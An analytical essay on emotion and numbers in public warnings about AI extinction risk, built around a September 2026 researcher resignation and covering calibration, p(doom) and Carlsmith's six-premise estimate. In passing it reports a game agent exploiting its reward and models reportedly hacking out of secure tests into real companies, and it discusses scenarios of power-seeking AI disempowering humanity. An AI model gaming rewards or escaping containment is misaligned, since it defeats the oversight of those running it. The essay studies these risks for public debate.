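# Emotion and numbers in public warnings about AI risk

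## The dispute and the warnings of September 2026

Some researchers, executives and campaigners have warned the public for years that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. In 2023, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026), hundreds of them signed a statement asking governments to take extinction by AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Much of the argument is about whether such warnings should show fear, grief or some other emotion, and whether they should include a probability.

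Both choices became news in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, or AI smarter than the ablest humans. He said the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. He urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable.

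Coxon did not say in the thread how likely he thought extinction was. "Could" can mean one chance in two or one in a million, and his sentence about extinction reports what other people believe. He listed abilities that future systems might have, such as hacking anything and acquiring real power, but did not explain how those abilities would lead to everyone's death. He also did not say whether the models of September 2026 were already dangerous in this way.

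Coxon filled some of these gaps in interviews. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All*. On 11 September he gave a number, which TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) paraphrased as a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years unless AI companies get things in check. He told the BBC there was a "strong chance" that everyone could die "in the immediate future" if progress does not slow, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Someone who heard only the BBC interview would have been unlikely to guess 10% in ten years.

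Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, or making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values, replied to the thread within an hour and a half. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted most of his post, in which he wrote that AI "could kill all humans", put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He then clarified that he considers the risk from present models low, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reported. He worries instead about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that then do the same.

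Hubinger's post is more definite than Coxon's thread because it specifies an event (all humans die), a cause, a period and a number. But "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so it covers a credence of 11% and one of 90%. Hubinger did not say how he arrived at the figure, or whether it assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are. The figure was also his own, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Anthropic had not officially assigned any such probability. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed the period he gave from "the next decade" to "this decade".

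Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and a copy of his opening post in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, shows 169 million views a week after the resignation. X counts views, and one user can account for several, so neither figure is a reliable count of readers. On 10 September, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced both men's posts with their view counts. Hubinger's post with the percentage had 40.2 million views, and Coxon's post about being killed by the end of the decade had 24.1 million. Hubinger had quoted Coxon's post inside his own, so his readers got both, and the difference in views is weak evidence that the percentage spread more widely than the expression of fear.

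### Emotion and quantification as separate choices

Hubinger's post has an exclamation mark and a percentage in it, and a reader who disliked it might not stop to ask which of the two was the trouble. They come apart easily. Here is one warning in four wordings:

| | Without a probability | With a probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Advanced AI could cause human extinction within ten years. | I put the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction within ten years at 10%. |
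| **Fearful** | I am frightened, for my children and for yours, that advanced AI could cause human extinction within ten years. | I am frightened, for my children and for yours, because I put the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction within ten years at 10%. |

Within a few days, people who work on AI made statements close to each of these. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. Asianet Newsable quotes no number or outburst from him. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Drake Thomas of Anthropic swore as he wrote that he and his colleagues were scared. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development terrifying and said he did not know what probability he would give literal extinction. Zeteo also collected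 these remarks. Hubinger's statement is closest to the fearful wording with a number, though his tone is more insistent than afraid.

A warning can express emotion with or without giving numbers, but the effects of emotion and numbers on readers may not be independent. A calm sentence that gives everyone a 10% chance of dying may well frighten people more than a sentence that expresses fear but gives no figure. Only experiments can settle whether it does.

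The critics objected to different things. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number. He argued that people take a percentage from a senior researcher for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He also endorsed a post by Bryan Cantrill, who called technologists irresponsible for spreading such fear. A person can accept one objection and reject the other, since Cantrill's applies to a warning that says only "I am frightened" and Gold's does not. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that security experts shared part of the concern and wanted tighter oversight, but without panic. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, disagreed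 about the facts, which a change of tone would not resolve. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon.

### Credence, calibration and p(doom)

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a person's own probability for a claim. It need not come from a frequency or a model. Choices between bets can give it a definite meaning. Suppose someone can win a prize if a named event happens, or the same prize if a ten-sided die shows a 1. If she prefers the bet on the event, her credence is above 10%. A bet on extinction has to stay imaginary, because the prize would be worthless. Unlike the uncertainty about the die, which comes from chance, Hubinger's is mostly epistemic, which means it comes from limited knowledge. Nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to control, and more research could change the figure a lot.

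Some percentages in warnings express a level of risk the speaker would refuse to accept, rather than an estimate of how likely the harm is. For example, Common Dreams quoted William Lawrence, a candidate for the US House, who said that he could not see the future but that "even a 5% chance" of a loose bioweapon or a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy was too great.

P(doom) is the field's informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time limits vary, so two people's figures may not be comparable. Even people who share a definition and a figure can disagree about the risk. The claim can be split into three steps: superhuman AI arrives in the period, it then escapes human control, and the loss of control then kills everyone. If one person gives these steps probabilities of 20%, 50% and 100%, and another gives 80%, 25%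 and 50%, both get a p(doom) of 10%, but they disagree about when the technology will arrive, how hard it is to control, and what happens if control fails.

A credence can be used to calculate the expected number of lives saved by reducing a risk. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He multiplied 0.001 by a world population of a little over eight billion. His figure is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by one-thousandth of its value would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

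Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 separate claims a 10% chance, about five should come true. Anywhere from one to nine could easily be chance, but if 15 come true, which is 30%, she has been understating these risks. The test needs many claims with known outcomes, because a single 10% claim is compatible with either result. And if this particular claim comes true, nobody will be left to score it. "More than 10%" is even harder to test, because 15 or 45 of the 50 claims could come true without contradicting a forecaster who used that phrase for each of them.

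The usual alternative to a number is a verbal probability, a likelihood given in words. Coxon's "strong chance" is one, and so is "a very real possibility", which Senator Bernie Sanders used the same week for the prospect of AI escaping human control. Emotional framing, by contrast, means presenting the same risk in a way that expresses or arouses a particular emotion. That emotion can be hope rather than fear, as in the passage of Coxon's thread where he calls himself optimistic about coordination between companies. Researchers call a message a fear appeal when it describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do, even if the writer never mentions being afraid.

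### What would count as a better debate

Both sides tend to defend their preferred wording by citing its effect on public debate. Coxon's defenders can point to the attention he got, while Gold worries that listeners will mistake a guess for expertise. A style of warning can do well on one of these effects and badly on the other. "Quality of debate" can mean at least four things.

The simplest measure is accuracy, or whether people believe what is true. Researchers can test this with factual questions. After Hubinger's posts, for example, a survey could ask whether he thinks present models are likely to kill everyone (he does not). For forecasts, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone stated and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. If one of ten claims comes true, a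 forecaster who gave each claim 10% scores 0.09, and one who gave each 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gave 90% to the claim that came true and 1% to each of the others scores about 0.001. The score therefore depends on telling the claims apart as well as on calibration, which matters because someone can be perfectly calibrated and still rather uninformative. Researchers cannot apply it to extinction, for the reason already given, so they have to study nearer and smaller events instead.

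Debate can also improve when people's confidence better matches their evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long held that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argues that this outcome is more than 98% likely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay from inside the community that worries about AI, holds that his argument cannot support so much confidence and that the overconfidence may have damaged the credibility of the whole issue. An experimenter can look for the same fault in readers by giving strong reasons to one group and weak reasons to another. If both groups become equally confident, something other than the evidence is influencing their confidence.

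The best-known measure of how speakers give and answer reasons is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published in 2003 for use on parliamentary debates. Coders read each speech, find the demand in it (a proposal about what should or should not happen) and rate how the speaker justifies it. The lowest rating goes to a demand with no reason, the next to a reason with no stated link to the demand, the next to one complete justification, and the highest to two or more. Coders also record whether the speaker appeals to the common good or to a group's interests, whether the speaker ignores counterarguments or treats them with contempt or respect, and whether the speaker offers a compromise.

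If the index is applied loosely to September 2026, Coxon gets some credit for raising the obvious objection (if these people believe it, why do they keep building?) and answering it separately for each company. Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, gets little for replying that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking "your AC guy about climate change". Hubinger's first post contains no demand, so a strict coder would have nothing to rate. The index also doesn't measure whether claims are true, so a speaker can score very well by supporting a false claim with two complete justifications.

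The last issue is whether people's policy views fit their beliefs about the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and wants nothing done about it may still have a consistent view. For example, Coxon says his former colleagues carry on because they believe rivals would build the technology less responsibly if Anthropic stopped. To measure this fit, researchers have to ask the same people about the risk, the policy, and whether the proposed response would work. A poll that asks only about the policy, like the one that week in which 68% of likely US voters backed a pause, cannot measure it.

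None of these is persuasion, which means moving people toward the speaker's view. Suppose good evidence puts the chance that a certain river floods this year at 5%. A resident who believed 2% reads a vivid warning and now believes 30%. The warning persuaded her, but her error grew from three percentage points to 25. A duller notice that brought her to 6% would have moved her much less and informed her better. Informing people can even lower their concern. Anyone who had taken Hubinger's first post to mean that the chatbot on their phone might kill them should have come away from his remark about present models less worried and closer to what he believes.

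Gowers said that he had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. A study that reports only that a message made people more worried cannot resolve that uncertainty. In the river example, people's concern can be compared with the 5% figure. No agreed figure exists for extinction by AI, so a rise in concern might bring people closer to a well-founded belief or take them past it.

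## Whether people who fear AI should say so in public

Eleven months before Coxon resigned, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a conference in Berkeley that he was "deeply afraid". His speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), described a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that people in 2025 were like that child, except that when they turn on the light they find real creatures, meaning AI systems. He thought many people would rather believe that these systems were ordinary objects, like the clothes.

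Clark explained his fear with an example from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about an AI agent that was learning to race a boat in a video game. The agent learned to drive in circles over the same target because this scored more than finishing the race, and it kept doing so even though the boat repeatedly caught fire. Clark sees the same problem in language models, because the reward they get in training only roughly matches what people want from them. His other reasons were that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool, and that AI had begun to write parts of the code for its successors.

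Clark concluded that people who work on AI should tell the public that they feel anxious, excited and worried. He said they should also listen, because public debate can lead to much bigger changes in policy than debate among specialists. He urged people who are anxious about jobs or children's mental health to force companies like his to publish what they know.

The bedroom story supports this less than it seems to. The child is equally afraid before the light goes on, whether the shape in the dark is a creature or clothes. Only the light shows which it is. In Clark's speech, the evidence that plays this role is the boat, the tests and the code, which a reader can examine without knowing how Clark feels. From his fear, the reader also learns that someone who knows the evidence well takes it very seriously.

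### Candour and tone

Coxon's charge that insiders soften their language for the press makes this a question of honesty. A frightened researcher who sounds relaxed may lead listeners to think she sees little danger, which misleads them even if everything she says is true. Other reports give the charge some support. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) drew on months of conversations with dozens of people at the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* relayed a New York Times report that an Anthropic employee had reacted in an internal chat with the words "Jacob took the group chat public". Outsiders still can't check what Coxon heard in private, and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

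The most developed version of the candour argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI treats candid communication as a good default. Its president, Nate Soares, goes further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), arguing that softened warnings make listeners suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction. They didn't, and he thinks politicians therefore took the bill for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors, since a yearly report seemed too little to ask for if people really believed that everyone might die.

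The governor vetoed the bill. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly weaker version might have become law, and Soares admits that the episode fits both readings. He puts more weight on the response to the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Endorsements of a book are also poor evidence of how the public would react to a post expressing fear.

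Soares also says that by courage he means naming the problem plainly, whatever the tone. People can be candid about a belief without showing emotion. A pilot can calmly tell passengers that an engine has failed without deceiving them, but calling the failure a small technical matter would deceive them even if his voice trembled. So the candour argument is strongest against people who leave out what they believe. It applies to tone only where listeners would take calm as a sign that the speaker isn't worried.

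A reader replied to Soares that people dislike it when a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, because they feel they have no room to ask why. The reader recommended stating concerns plainly while acknowledging which parts the listener may doubt. Soares largely agreed.

### Fear as a judgement

Some philosophers give emotion a larger role than this. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about the value of things we don't fully control. To fear for a child is to judge that the child matters enormously and that something bad may happen to her. Sabine Roeser argued in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) that emotions can alert people to moral features of a technological risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed agreed to it and whether they share in the benefits.

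Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is a complaint of that sort, since gamblers normally stake their own money. A probability alone doesn't show whether people agreed to the risk. If eight billion people had voted to accept a 10% risk of extinction, the risk would be just as deadly, but he would have one less reason to be indignant.

On this view, a frightened speaker can still be wrong. Someone terrified on a safe flight knows what she could lose but overestimates the chance of losing it. The view also doesn't imply that spreading fear does good. Nussbaum herself argued in *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018) that fear harms democratic life, partly because frightened people look for someone to blame. Her theory and Roeser's make it reasonable to ask a frightened speaker what she thinks is at stake, how likely she thinks the loss is, and why.

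### How likely a harm must be before people should listen

Another argument for public warnings is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Huw Price, a philosopher who formerly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), and it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

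Price uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher. Price's figure is per flight and Hubinger's is per decade, but no plausible conversion would close a gap that large.

The standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is large enough, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. For example, NASA's managers accepted a 1 in 100,000 risk to seven people. If the acceptable risk shrinks in exact proportion to the number of lives, the limit for eight billion people is about 1 in 114 trillion, and the risk in almost any story about the end of the world would exceed it. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this answers the objection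 only for listeners who place some trust in the experts who gave those probabilities.

Soares, who wants more warnings, thinks speakers who believe the danger is substantial do harm when they argue instead that even a small chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about. One of his readers pointed out that people often hear such arguments and have learned to ignore them.

Price's principle also doesn't specify what taking a risk seriously involves. Paying researchers to investigate is cheap, so even a small probability of harm can justify it. A ban on more capable models could delay new medicines, so it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before supporting one. The principle supports only giving a warning a hearing, and it applies equally whether the speaker is calm or frightened.

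### Grief and resignation

People who fear a harm may still think it can be avoided, but grief normally follows a loss, so a person who grieves in advance treats the loss as nearly certain. The best-known case is a post that Yudkowsky published on April 1, 2022, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by its log odds of survival.

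If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Improving the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 therefore adds one unit, and so does improving them from 1:10 to 2:10. The first change raises the probability of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the second raises it by about seven and a half points. Someone who measures progress in log odds therefore has a reason to keep working when survival looks very unlikely.

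The reasoning behind this was partly psychological. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, even when some action would improve the odds. Dignity was meant to give them a goal they could make progress on. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted, for the sake of argument, the aim of raising the log odds, but called the framing "demotivating and depressing". Among other readers, one wrote that the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment, and another that it had brought them to tears.

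Yudkowsky was writing on a forum whose readers mostly knew his arguments. The post would have had serious faults as a warning to strangers. It announced near-certain doom two months before he published his detailed list of reasons, and because it appeared on April Fools' Day, it was hard to tell how much of it he meant. He later endorsed a commenter's view that only the title and one answer were jokes.

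People who quit AI companies now often publish their reasons, and some of these letters have a similar tone. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic before Coxon did, wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises. Gizmodo mocked him for offering a footnote about a "poly-crisis" instead of naming the perils. Readers of such a letter learn that the writer is distressed but find little else to agree or disagree with. Coxon left gaps in his thread, but he at least said what he feared and who he thought should act.

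### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, the day after Clark published his speech, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked him on X. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted Sacks as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said his company agreed with the administration in many areas.

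Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving that post. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei answered that his company tries to support rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones. He said many of these rules exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

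Outsiders can check part of a charge of regulatory capture without knowing anyone's motives, by working out who would bear the cost of each proposed rule. An exemption that covers start-ups is evidence against capture, but not proof, because a growing company may pass the threshold long before it can afford a large compliance department. Sacks also objected that a government agency for AI, which he compared to the offices that license American drivers, would create long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. This objection is separate from the charge of capture, because queues would delay Anthropic's models too.

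Showing that Anthropic's leaders are sincere would not refute Sacks either. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But sincere people can support rules that enrich them, and a company can have both moral and commercial motives. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated these two motives in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws brought them customers.

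### Whether frightening warnings sell AI

Some sceptics think the warnings are advertising. In Prothom Alo's summary, they argue that a technology that could destroy the world must be powerful, and that powerful technology attracts investment. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the possibility of destruction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Anthropic was seeking investors in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that it aimed to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* added that the companies asking governments to take more responsibility often also want many more data centres.

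Some of the charges against the warnings seem to conflict. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, whom Price quotes, wrote that talk of all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Sacks says that Anthropic uses such talk to bring about regulation. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making it harder to build data centres. A warning could attract investors and repel voters, so Baker and the critics who call the warnings a sales pitch might both be right. It's harder to see how a warning could make regulation both more and less likely, unless its effect differs between governments or between rules.

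The accusation of marketing is also less convincing against some speakers than others. An executive who says his product is both dangerous and the best available may well be trying to sell it. Coxon's thread seems unlikely to be an advertisement for either company, because it suggested a temporary ban.

### Present harms and lost credibility

*Nature*'s editors also objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote, and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". Critics who agree usually mention job losses and software that discriminates against minorities.

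Price answers that people can care about both extinction and discrimination, and that good regulation has to deal with both. He cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. But he concedes that time and money are finite. The objection therefore depends on whether concern about extinction replaces concern about discrimination or adds to it, which researchers have tested on readers. A legislature may work differently, since it has a fixed number of days to hold hearings and pass laws.

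The last worry is that warnings lose their effect when nothing happens. Newport recalled, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Lichtenberg (2026) noted, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, that others had given Coxon's warning before. A reporter who covers AI for Fortune (2026) wrote that yet another doomsday post had left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

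The stronger a speaker's warning, the more credibility she should lose if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If ten years pass safely, a listener who trusted them equally at the start should favour the sceptic only slightly, by about 53 to 47, because the first person gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99.9%. If the first person had put the chance of catastrophe at 98%, the listener should favour the sceptic by about 50 to 1. The engineer Newport remembers was certain, and so deserved to lose a lot of credibility. Coxon would deserve to lose little for his 10% estimate if no catastrophe happened, and somewhat more for saying there was a "strong chance".

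Listeners may lump all warnings about AI together, in which case careful speakers will lose credibility when reckless ones are wrong. A warning can also look false if companies respond to it and prevent the harm.

### Motive and sincerity as evidence

Suppose a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors. Its warning then gives listeners no reason to think extinction more or less likely than they did before. Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, except where those motives affect their credibility.

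A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word, as with Coxon's account of what colleagues say in private. They matter much less when there is a recording, such as Clark and Amodei's video of the boat that kept catching fire. Critics' interests matter in the same way. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and people who invest in AI start-ups can gain from light regulation. Gizmodo agreed with him that regulatory capture is a real concern in AI, but hinted that he had interests of his own.

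Coxon's finances make him easier to trust on this point. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there. He still holds equity in OpenAI, however. Giving up money is good evidence that he means what he says, though people also do this for beliefs that turn out to be false.

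Insiders' sincere fear is evidence of danger only if they would be less likely to feel it when the danger is small. If a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI development is seriously dangerous, and a 90% chance that insiders would be afraid if it were, how much their fear should move her depends on how likely she thinks they would be to feel it anyway. If she thinks there is a 60% chance they would be afraid even if AI development weren't seriously dangerous, learning of their fear should raise her 5% estimate to about 7%. If she thinks that chance is 9%, her estimate should rise to about 34%.

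There are reasons to think many insiders would be afraid in either case. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it probably attracts people who were already worried. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 that called for ways to slow automated AI development, but insiders talk to one another, so the signatories' judgments are not independent. Marks wrote that more senior people tend to be more concerned. This may be because they have seen more evidence, or because the most worried people joined first.

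On the other hand, insiders know some things that outsiders can't find out, including how unreleased models behave. Their fear may be the public's first sign of what they know, but it would be much better evidence if they also published what they had seen.

### The facts in dispute

Albergotti traced the quarrel between Sacks and Clark to different expectations of the technology. Sacks sees gradual improvement in a competitive market and thinks predictions of disaster already look wrong. Clark thinks AI may learn to improve itself, which could make progress much faster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, Clark's fear is misplaced. Marks says researchers have no reliable way to align the systems they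 build, only methods that "nudge" them toward better behaviour. He points to models that hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies without anyone asking them to.

They also disagree about how much warning there will be. Like Coxon, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell doesn't fear extinction from current systems, and he told AFP that human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two. He thinks governments may wait for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl before they act. Waiting is a reasonable policy only if the first serious failures will be small enough to learn from.

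People also disagree about the warnings themselves. Baker blames leaders like Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei thinks the main cause is a lack of trust. He thinks the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered promised benefits such as cures for cancer.

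## Whether claims about AI catastrophe should carry a probability

People who agree that advanced AI poses a "serious risk" can disagree widely about how big the risk is. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Many people in both groups could honestly sign a statement calling the risk "serious", and its readers wouldn't learn that the signers disagreed.

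Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, made this point in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) and added that people can track a number over time. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" and Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Someone reading only these statements could not easily have told that the danger was growing.

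Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because by Bayes' rule, seeing an event she gave a 1% chance can multiply her credence in anything else by at most 100. Her estimate could therefore rise to at most one in ten thousand. Nobody could have found this mistake if Hickman had written only that the sceptic would become much more worried.

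The other main argument for numbers is that people who act under uncertainty rely on a probability anyway. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and, if a disaster were coming, would prevent $1 trillion in damage. Judged by expected cost, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above one in a thousand. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if she has never thought of a figure. But she needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below one in a thousand, which is much easier than choosing between 4% and 6%.

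### Carlsmith's estimate

Hubinger gave a percentage without showing how he reached it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed his working by splitting the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and giving a credence for each.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
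|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
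| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. People might survive such an event, so his figure and Hubinger's are for different events.

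Multiplying the credences is correct only because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who forgets this and estimates how likely disempowerment is as of today will enter a much lower number, and in effect count the same doubts several times.

The total is proportional to each credence. Doubling premise 3 to 80% while leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total to about 10.3%. Cutting only premise 5, from 40% to 10%, lowers it to about 1.3%. Raising premise 6 to certainty has little effect, giving a total of 5.4%. Two readers who disagree about the total can therefore identify the premise they disagree on and argue about that.

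In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new credences for the premises. A change to one premise could have taken the total past 10% only if premise 3 or premise 5 had risen from 40% to about 78%. Smaller increases in several premises could also have done it. For example, raising each of the first five credences by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, takes the total just past 10%.

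Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he used low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He gave numbers anyway because he thought they conveyed his views better than the phrase "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive.

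This method can understate the risk. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final estimate. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that happen by other routes, for which he would have added a percentage point or two.

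The estimate also depends on how a forecaster handles uncertainty about each step. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates replaced single credences with ranges and arrived at a best estimate of about 1.6%. He argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean is 1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. For a single bet she should use 5%, because that is how often she would expect to lose. But if she reports only "about 5%", readers won't learn that she sees an even chance that the risk is only 0.1%.

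### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. They criticised probability estimates of AI catastrophe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by reasoning from past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

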